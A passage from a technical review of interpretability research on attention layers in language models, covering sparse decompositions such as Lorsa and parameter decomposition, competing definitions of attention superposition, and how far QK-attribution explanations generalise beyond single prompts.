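A feature can therefore use several heads, and can subtract one head's pattern from another's. The weights $\ell_h$ are the same for every prompt, unlike the head loadings in an attribution graph.

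Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders, with 100,000 features, on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and often several of them had almost identical weights.

To test whether features needed more than one head, they trained another version in which each feature could use only one. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often attended between apparently unrelated tokens. This is good evidence that heads share work, but not that the layer has more behaviours than heads, because the same gap could appear if two heads did the same job together.

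Some of the sharing may extend across layers. The same researchers trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. The two layers were the ones with the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers might share less.

Neither of these methods explains where the attention patterns come from. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learns new patterns. It replaces a layer with thousands of small heads, called units here, and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. It used about 6,000 units for a 12-head layer of Pythia-160M, with up to 64 active on any token, and about 32,000 units for a 32-head layer of Llama 3.1-8B, with up to 128 active.

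Lorsa's units share QK circuits, in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Ideally each unit would have its own circuit, with one dimension for the comparison and one for the output, but performance dropped significantly when the comparison had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so Lorsa keeps the original number. Each group therefore resembles an ordinary head in which only a few output directions are active at a time. The units in some groups seem related, but those in others have no obvious connection, so it isn't clear that a researcher can understand each unit independently.

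Many units are still easy to interpret. In Pythia, one unit continues repeated sequences only when the next word is "you". Its query side depends on features for the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and its key side depends on features for a "you" that followed the same token. Two of the model's original heads contribute almost equally to this unit. When Llama computes 36 + 62, three units carry information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for last digits from 4 to 6, and a third for last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 activates all three.

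In automated interpretability tests on Pythia, Lorsa units scored higher than attention-output SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the rest. However, most Lorsa units never became active. SAEs trained on the same outputs had this problem too, despite many attempts to tune the training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that attention outputs are low-rank even when all the heads are combined, which may be one reason so many units and features stay inactive.

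Lorsa's attention patterns are also computed by the replacement rather than by the original model. Lorsa is trained only to match outputs, so a unit could produce the right output while attending for different reasons from the original heads. Expanding the unit's scores into feature pairs explains why it attends, but a researcher would still have to show that the original model attends for the same reasons.

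### One behaviour, many units

All three methods can split a single behaviour into many pieces because each unit writes along only one direction. A head that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token might copy information along 50 independent directions. Replacing it would take at least 50 units, all attending to the same places. Anthropic makes this criticism of all three methods and gives copying induction and succession as examples.

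The published results fit this description. Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. The multi-token transcoders have groups of induction features with nearly identical weights. Each group could also be parts of one behaviour, because features that use the same heads in the same way can differ only in what they copy.

Regrouping the pieces is not straightforward. Jermyn and colleagues sorted the transcoder features into clusters by their head weights. Cluster sizes varied smoothly from small to large, however many clusters they asked for. They had expected a gap between many small clusters for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying. A long list of narrow units may therefore reflect one broad behaviour, several overlapping ones, or something in between.

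### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train no replacement layer. With a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, they split the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads. The method has four parts:

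1. It writes each weight matrix as $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. Each piece $c$ has rank one, reading from the activations along $v_c$ and writing along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small and unimportant.
2. A second network estimates how much each piece matters to the model's output at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate is the piece's causal importance.
3. Training scales each piece to some level between its causal importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It picks some levels at random, and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
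4. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces low and discourage pieces that matter on many tokens.

Searching for damaging combinations makes it harder to dismiss pieces that the model uses. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test would count both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone would change the answer. The search would find this case, so both pieces would have to count as important.

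About 10,000 pieces remained in use across the model, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. For attention, the advantage of these pieces is that they can span heads. A layer's query matrix consists of the query matrices of all six heads stacked together, and the key matrix has the same structure. A piece therefore has one reading direction $v_c$ for the whole layer but writes a different vector into each head. The attention score in head $h$, apart from the remainder, becomes

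$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c^\top x_i)\; I^h_{c c'}(\tau)\; (v_{c'}^\top x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over query pieces, $c'$ over key pieces, and $I^h_{cc'}(\tau)$ is the strength with which the two interact at distance $\tau$. The strength depends on distance because the model uses rotary embeddings. As in QK attribution, each term multiplies two activations by a weight that doesn't depend on the prompt. Only this weight differs between heads, so one pair of pieces can influence all six at once.

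Bushnaq and colleagues focus on the model's second attention layer, where 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces remained in use, compared with 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. Because there are only 15 query pieces, each head's QK circuit, as they describe it, has a rank of at most 15, although the heads have 128 dimensions. In this layer, deciding where to attend seems to take far fewer pieces than copying information from those positions. This result is more encouraging than Jermyn and colleagues' attempt to match attention patterns with rank-one features, perhaps because every query piece here can interact with every key piece instead of only one.

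### A match that acts across heads

One head in this layer attends mostly to the previous token, and other heads also give that token a fair amount of attention. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one query piece and one key piece, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, not just the main one, the interaction between these pieces is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

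They tested this explanation in two ways. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the scores on example prompts removed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing the query piece from the model also greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across heads, while removing any other query piece made little difference.

The second test is less specific than the first because removing the query piece disrupts two pairs. The same query piece also interacts with another key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines, and this second pair draws attention to the most recent boundary in the text. Only the subtraction isolates the first pair, and it recalculates the scores without rerunning the rest of the model.

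Heads that share a match don't necessarily do the same thing. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared the OV circuits, the heads appeared to read largely different information from the recent tokens, though the measurements were close to what random matrices would give. The layer may use several heads to attend to the same tokens so that it can carry more information than one head could.

QK attribution would not easily show this match, because pieces active on nearly every token would probably contribute mostly to the bias terms. Each head's list would contain a large term between the query bias and the key bias, with no description and no sign that the same match was acting in the other heads.

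The pieces can also be more selective. One query piece is strongly active on verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It interacts with two key pieces, one for the word "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there is". The query piece is active on most of these verbs, but its causal importance is usually high only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", and not when it follows "he" or "they".

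These interactions are strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent from the other four, so the method doesn't spread every behaviour evenly over the layer. The detector is crude, because a verb late in a text can match an "it" from an earlier, unrelated sentence.

### How much a small model can show

Bushnaq and colleagues correctly criticise Kamath and colleagues for not finding a way to divide attention layers into functional units that can span several heads. Head loadings show which heads carried an edge, but the QK attributions are still listed separately for each head. If the same match drives ten heads, the researcher has to compare the lists to notice.

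However, Kamath and colleagues used their method to explain how a commercial model chooses an answer or checks a statement, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with 24 heads and describe attention behaviours involving nearby tokens, punctuation and simple grammar. A large model has more heads but also more for them to do, so we can't assume that its heads share work to the same extent. Bushnaq and colleagues' method may also need too much compute for a large model, since it trains a second network and searches for damaging combinations throughout training.

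Even in the small model, the decomposition is not exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with some estimated importance at each token, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. They also searched for combinations of pieces that would damage the predictions. After 20 steps of this search, the predictions were still fairly close to the original model's, but after 320 steps they no longer resembled them. Some pieces that the method counts as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically in certain combinations, although the researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search would be too strict a requirement.

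The method seems to avoid one problem of SAEs and transcoders, which tend to split broad features into narrower ones when they have more capacity. In a separate comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In their transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

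### Four definitions of attention superposition

Bushnaq and colleagues published their results in April 2026. In May, Anthropic's HeadVis paper stated that there was "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of attention superposition. The two papers seem to contradict each other, but they use the term differently. Earlier papers used it differently again:

| Source | What counts as attention superposition | Evidence in real models |
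|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues | Features that use several heads | Features limited to one head do much worse |
| Lorsa | Units spread over several heads, and heads that contain several units | About 25% of the learned units are spread over heads |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | More computations than heads they are spread over | Computations spread over heads, but no claim of superposition |
| HeadVis | A behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear from several together | No confirmed example |

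The previous-token match uses several heads, so it would count as attention superposition for Jermyn and colleagues, who reported "significant evidence" of it in 2025. It doesn't count by itself under the definition that Bushnaq and colleagues prefer, which also requires the layer to fit more computations into those heads than there are heads. They say that this might not happen in general.

It also does not meet the HeadVis definition, because a researcher who looked only at the main previous-token head would see what that head does. Anthropic excludes its own line-breaking heads for the same reason. Those heads work together on a complex calculation, but each can be understood alone.

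Which definition applies matters for QK attribution. If each head makes sense alone, a researcher can explain the heads one at a time and add up the results, and the main risk is missing some heads. If the heads are in the kind of superposition Anthropic is looking for, the separate explanations could be misleading. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* warns that a head's attention pattern may then include interference from its other computations, as when the first head in the toy example attends to A for two different rules.

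Anthropic suggests looking for such cases in places where heads attend only weakly. Some neurons have a clear meaning at high activations but contribute to an unrelated feature at low ones, and a group of heads might do the same. Many existing tools would miss this because they start from a head's strongest attention or largest outputs. The toy models don't settle the question either, since Anthropic is unsure whether the superposition they produce resembles anything in real heads.

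## How far an explanation holds beyond the prompt

QK attribution explains one attention score on one prompt. Researchers usually want to know what the head does in general, and so what it will do on prompts they haven't looked at. Getting there takes four claims:

1. The terms for pairs of components sum to the score.
2. The largest terms caused the head to attend where it did.
3. The labels on the features in those terms are right.
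4. The same pairs, or at least the same rule, operate on other inputs.

The sum is exact by algebra if it includes the error terms and treats the normalisation factors as fixed, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

The causal claim has moderate support. A large term can cancel in the softmax and so have no effect on attention, but when Kamath and colleagues steered features near the top of their lists, the model's answers changed roughly as they expected. They steered only the query or the key side at a time, so their results are stronger evidence that individual features matter than that the pairs do.

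Some labels are better supported than others. In the banana example, strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" in the queries produced the answer the model normally gives for a red banana, which is good evidence for both labels. But Gurnee and colleagues understood their newline features only after testing them on text wrapped at known widths.

This evidence covers only the prompt being studied, so an explanation could be entirely correct for "Aunt Sally" and wrong for prompts that name any other aunt. Generalisation can fail in two ways. A head might use the same feature pairs on new prompts without following the rule a researcher inferred from them, or it might follow the same rule using completely different pairs. Case studies in Anthropic's HeadVis paper suggest that both happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

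### A rule for years that stops at 1986

The line-width head also attends between the two parts of years such as 1776. Its attention patterns and attributions suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999.

Anthropic's researchers then tried different years in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown.

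Only 13 of the 1,000 years are exceptions, so someone who tested 50 years at random would have about an even chance of seeing none of them. But the exceptions probably matter more in ordinary text than in a random sample of years, since people write about the 1990s far more often than about the 1090s.

The HeadVis paper doesn't explain the cutoff. The later years might lack a feature that the earlier ones have, or another pair of features might lower their scores. The scores might also stay the same while another token attracts the attention. Comparing the attributions for 1986 and 1987 would help separate these cases. The attributions for 1776 alone can't, because they list what contributed to that score, not what would differ for another year.

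### One rule, different features

In the multiple-choice example, an "about to answer" feature matched a "correct answer" feature on the right option. When Anthropic's researchers looked at the ordinary text on which the same head was most active, none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question.

In attributions on other examples, including a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, the key side each time had features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query side had features for being about to produce such content. The OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended token. The original explanation was therefore correct, but it described one case of a broader pattern.

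The feature pairs did not carry over from one prompt to another. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature from the sentiment example. A researcher with only the list of pairs from the multiple-choice prompt would have had no reason to expect the head to do anything in a dialogue.

To find out whether these cases had anything in common, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and searched for other features that produced similar keys. The closest matches marked relevant content in other contexts. These features were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together.

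A head can group unrelated features simply by adding them together. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream represents "correct answer", another represents "the speaker who talks next", and the head's key is the sum of the two. The features are unrelated in the residual stream but produce identical keys, so any query that matches one will match the other. The researchers found the same kind of grouping on the query side. When they repeated the analysis for the years behaviour of the line-width head, the features with the largest weights were all about years.

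This is some evidence for a single rule, which is Anthropic's best guess. But the researchers examined only a handful of examples, and they say they have no description precise enough to test. "Content that the model has marked as relevant" could describe almost any token that a head attends to. With a more precise description, they could search a whole dataset for examples that don't fit.

In a poem, an induction head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. This follows the same pattern as textbook induction, but with a repeated sound instead of a repeated token. The pattern may hold across many prompts even though the features change from one to the next.

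### A head that avoids members of the same set

Another head, in the middle layers, attends mainly between the names of places, people and teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who played for Real Madrid. They suspected that the head suppresses attention to names that belong with the current one, which they called same-set suppression.

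A test of the idea used 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which four cities were in the country and one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. If the head's attention didn't depend on which city was foreign, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights supported the result. The researchers computed queries for countries and keys for cities from short fixed phrases, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

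Based on these numbers, the head appears to lower the scores of a country's own cities without raising the scores of foreign ones. The foreign city would then get the most attention only because the other cities' scores are lower. This has a large effect in a list of five cities, but it might have hardly any in ordinary text, where few tokens belong to the same set.

The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's top examples did not involve places, and others showed strong attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Anthropic's researchers think they found only part of what the head does with places.

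One confusing example did turn out to be related. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The QK attributions showed an Ivory Coast feature on the query side raising the score through a Zambian feature on "a". The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
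|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so the researchers searched for an earlier head that could have written the Zambian feature at that token. They found one that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads. Looking at the tokens alone would not have revealed this connection.

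The substitutions support the rule but leave a lot unexplained. A different country usually attracts more attention than Zambia does, but the median of 0.27 is less than a third of the value for Ivory Coast, so something besides being a different country must have contributed. Here the country that doesn't fit does the attending, whereas in the test sentences a country attended to the city that didn't fit. Anthropic treats both as cases of one broader behaviour, which is plausible, but the 98% result doesn't test it.

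### Reading the weights without a prompt

Researchers can generalise an explanation by choosing better prompts or by using no prompts at all. Leaving aside normalisation and distance, the virtual weight of a query-key feature pair depends only on the model and the SAE. A researcher can therefore calculate it for every pair and list the strongest matches in a head.

Such lists can be hard to interpret. In a table for one head in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, 14 of the 31 strongest pairs have the same query feature, which has an automatic label about numbers or symbols in lists. The key features paired with it include ones for the Hall of Fame, surfaces, interviews and legal cases, with no obvious rule connecting them.

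Another head in the same layer has a clearer pattern. These are its weights for a feature about court proceedings and a feature about structured data, such as program code:

| | Key: court proceedings | Key: structured data |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: court proceedings** | 0.324 | −0.316 |
| **Query: structured data** | −0.334 | 0.323 |

The products of the two diagonals are 0.104 and 0.105, so the table is almost exactly rank 1. The four weights amount to a single comparison along a direction with legal text at one end and structured data at the other. But court reports rarely contain program code, so the two negative weights may seldom affect a real attention score. This is partly why Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask to remove virtual weights.

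Liu and Deng take the weights further by simulating attention over the whole dictionary. They calculate a score for every query feature with every key feature, and then apply a softmax across all the key features:

$$a_{fg} = \frac{e^{V_{fg}}}{\sum_{g'} e^{V_{fg'}}},$$

where $V_{fg}$ is the virtual weight with each feature's direction normalised separately. This is like imagining a text in which every feature in the dictionary appears once, alone on its own token.

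They call a feature a query specialist if its top ten key features receive more than 95% of this simulated attention in at least one head. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention from its top ten query features. They found both kinds at every depth in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Liu and Deng then tested these features in the running models. They removed each one on the prompt where it was most active and measured the change in attention in the head they had identified. They compared this with the effect of removing another feature that had a similar decoder length and was active at the same position. Across 35 sets of up to 100 comparisons, removing the identified feature had the larger effect 93–100% of the time for query specialists and 88–98% of the time for key hubs. Removing the typical query specialist had at least 43 times the effect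 of removing its comparison feature.

So the weights alone are enough to find features that direct attention. But as with steering, removing a feature doesn't show which of its pairs mattered. Testing each feature only on its most favourable prompt also doesn't show how often it directs attention on other prompts.

The simulated softmax can also rank pairs very differently from the softmax over a real text. Suppose a query feature in a dictionary of 16,000 has a weight of 10 with a key feature that never occurs in the same text, a weight of 3 with one that often does, and zero with all the others. The second key feature would get about 0.05% of the simulated attention. In a real text of 20 tokens, if one token had that feature at an activation of 1 and the others had no relevant features, that token would get 51%.

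Virtual weights therefore cover every input in one sense, because they don't depend on a choice of prompts. But they don't show which interactions occur, how strong the features are when they do, or what else competes for attention, all of which depend on the text.

### Rules that make predictions about new text

A rule such as "this feature is active when 'then' follows 'If'" predicts when the feature will be active in new text, so it is easier to test than a table of weights. Friedman and colleagues automatically extracted rules like this from GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*.

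They trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention head, and tried to predict when each SAE feature would be active from the residual-stream features that the head reads. The basic rule is a skip-gram of the form "if $k$ appeared earlier and the current token has $q$, then output feature $u$ is active". It requires two positive weights, one in the QK circuit so that $q$ attends to $k$, and one in the OV circuit so that the head turns $k$ into $u$.

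With 24,576 query features and 24,576 key features, each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. The researchers kept the 100 key features that promoted the output feature most, and the 100 query features that attended most strongly to each of those, leaving 10,000 pairs. They ranked these pairs either by weights alone or by each pair's effect on the output feature on a small set of texts.

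Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features per head and tested the rules on texts they had not used to choose the pairs. For each feature, half the texts were among those where it was most active, and in the other half it was inactive. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. In later layers, the rules worked less well and needed more pairs.

The explanation of one feature in the first layer was little more than "If" followed by "then". Another feature was active in various texts about vehicles, and its rules combined words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with words such as "sober" and "cruise". Its list of rules is longer, but each rule works separately, so the list is still easy to understand.

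This is a better test of generality than any that Kamath and colleagues reported, but it is lenient. The inactive texts were random, so few would have resembled the active ones closely enough for a rule to misclassify them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours rules that identify most active texts over rules that rarely mislabel inactive ones. The test also covers only whether a feature is active, not how strongly.

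### Rules triggered by what is missing

Some of the rules also depend on something being absent. One first-layer feature is active at the ends of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but it is suppressed if "twitter" also appears in the text. In the QK circuit, "com" has a larger weight with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079), so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". In the OV circuit, "twitter" has a weight of −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so attending to it contributes almost nothing to the feature.

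The effect comes from competition in the softmax. In an example with larger, invented scores, "://" scores 4 and five other tokens each score 0, so the head gives "://" 92% of its attention. If the text also contains "twitter" with a score of 5, the share for "://" falls to 26%, and with a second "twitter" it falls to 15%. The score for "://" is 4 in all three cases, and its list of feature pairs does not change.

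Friedman and colleagues call the competing feature a distractor. They tested distractors in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text. On average, the output feature became less active with each copy. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many features have a distractor. For the first layer, it gives more than a quarter in one place and more than a third in another, and it also reports that most skip-gram features have one. Distractors would be common even at the lowest figure, and they become more frequent in later layers.

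A researcher who looks only at a feature's strongest examples is unlikely to discover an absence rule, because the distractor is usually missing from those examples. QK attributions on the same examples are unlikely to reveal the rule either. They would correctly explain why "com" attended to "://", but the researcher would then wrongly predict the same attention in a link to Twitter.

The researchers also found a few counting rules. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A rule based on a single query position and a single key position can't describe this, because the effect depends on the total attention that all the copies receive.

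These rules still assume that one feature on each token is enough, whatever other features are active there. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, two matches add up, and the same head could have a third that subtracts from the total. Friedman and colleagues give a similar case, in which "then" attends to "If" unless "If" is too far back. They leave it to future work to develop rules that balance several matches.

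### The same task in different words

Researchers have also tested whether a model uses the same mechanism for different wordings of a task. Most of these studies compare circuits (the components and connections that matter for a task) rather than pairs of query and key features. If the circuit changes with the wording, an explanation of the attention inside it probably doesn't apply to the new wording.

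In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 Small has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. They took 1,000 prompts with different sentence templates, found a circuit for each prompt, and measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared.

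The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks, and in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

They also describe a failed intervention, in which they took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and applied its activations to another prompt, where the model then favoured singular verbs. A researcher who understood the first prompt correctly would still have steered the model the wrong way on the second.

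Training the model to use fewer weights didn't clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The model might have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for verb agreement. Inserting a circuit's activations from one template into another controlled the verb about as well as inserting activations from the same template. The circuit also worked for 36 new verb pairs and after most changes to the sentence, though not when an adverb came before the verb. The exception was the simplest template, whose activations did not work in the other templates, although theirs worked in it.

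These results are less contradictory than they seem. Wu and colleagues compared separate circuits for each prompt, while the other study tested whether one chosen circuit was sufficient for several templates. A large enough circuit could pass the second test by including the different connections needed for each template.

How far an explanation holds also depends on how much the wording changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B as they rate text. It then traces them again with the instructions reworded but the labels for each part of the prompt unchanged. In one comparison, the old and new circuits shared about 75% of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%, so rewording made no more difference than using new examples. Renaming the labels as well reduced the overlap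 to 39–56% in one set of results.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes evaluating models by whether they use the same circuit for different subtasks of a task. Sun calls this stability and reports that asking a model to reason step by step can increase it. How far an explanation generalizes therefore depends on the model as well as on the explanation. An explanation from one prompt should carry over better if the model handles the other prompts the same way.

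*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* provides the most relevant evidence for QK attribution because it compares the signals that cause attention. On the indirect object task, the circuits for individual prompts formed distinct clusters. The same heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which corresponded to different ways of identifying the right name. When the researchers gave the task in several languages, the models reused components, but the signals were often specific to a language.

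The same head can appear in two circuits and attend for different reasons in each. Comparing lists of heads, as most circuit studies do, would therefore overestimate how far an explanation of attention generalises. For example, a QK attribution from an English prompt might need a new set of features for the same prompt in French, even though the same head copies the name in both languages.

### When separate explanations can be combined

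If mechanisms vary between prompts, a general account of a model has to combine many local ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this works only under a strict condition, which they built into their method for splitting a model's weights into pieces. For any input, removing any combination of the pieces that the explanation leaves out, not just all of them at once, should leave the model's output unchanged.

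They illustrate the reason with a decomposition that is useless by design. For each text in the training data, someone invents a separate piece of the weights, chosen so that the model produces the right output on that text using only that piece. One more piece makes up the difference between the sum of these pieces and the original weights. Every training text then has a perfect explanation with a single piece, but the explanations are only a lookup table. They don't describe how the model works or help explain a new text.

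The lookup table passes a test that removes all the other pieces at once. It fails the stricter test, which leaves some of them in, because the piece for one text will generally disrupt the output on another.

The condition also allows explanations to be merged. Suppose the pieces in $S_1$ explain the output on text $x_1$, and the pieces in $S_2$ explain the output on text $x_2$. If unused pieces are harmless in any combination, then

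$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1} \theta_c\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_c\Big),$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\theta_c$ is piece $c$ of its weights. The same holds for $x_2$, so the combined set explains both texts. A researcher could then start with single prompts and build up to a whole task.

QK attributions have no such guarantee. In the worked example, three terms add up to the score of 3.5 for "Sue". Suppose there were also two terms of 4 and −4, which a researcher left out because they cancel. The explanation would still give the right score. But if the explanation of another prompt included the feature pair behind the −4 and not the one behind the 4, merging the two explanations would lower the score for "Sue" to −0.5. The predicted attention would be 19% instead of 93%, although both explanations gave the right scores on their own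 prompts.

Their own decomposition meets the condition only in part. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of unimportant pieces, the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models rose steeply with the length of the search:

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a divergence of 0.83 means the altered model typically gives 2.3 times less probability to the tokens the original model would produce. Its text at that point is not complete nonsense. At 40.2 the factor is more than 10<sup>17</sup>, so the original predictions are completely lost.

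Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to be robust when researchers remove the pieces they would realistically remove, on the texts they would realistically use. They don't aim for complete robustness, because a long enough search can find ways to add up many small interactions that normally make no difference. They don't know how much robustness local explanations need in order to combine, or whether their decomposition has that much.
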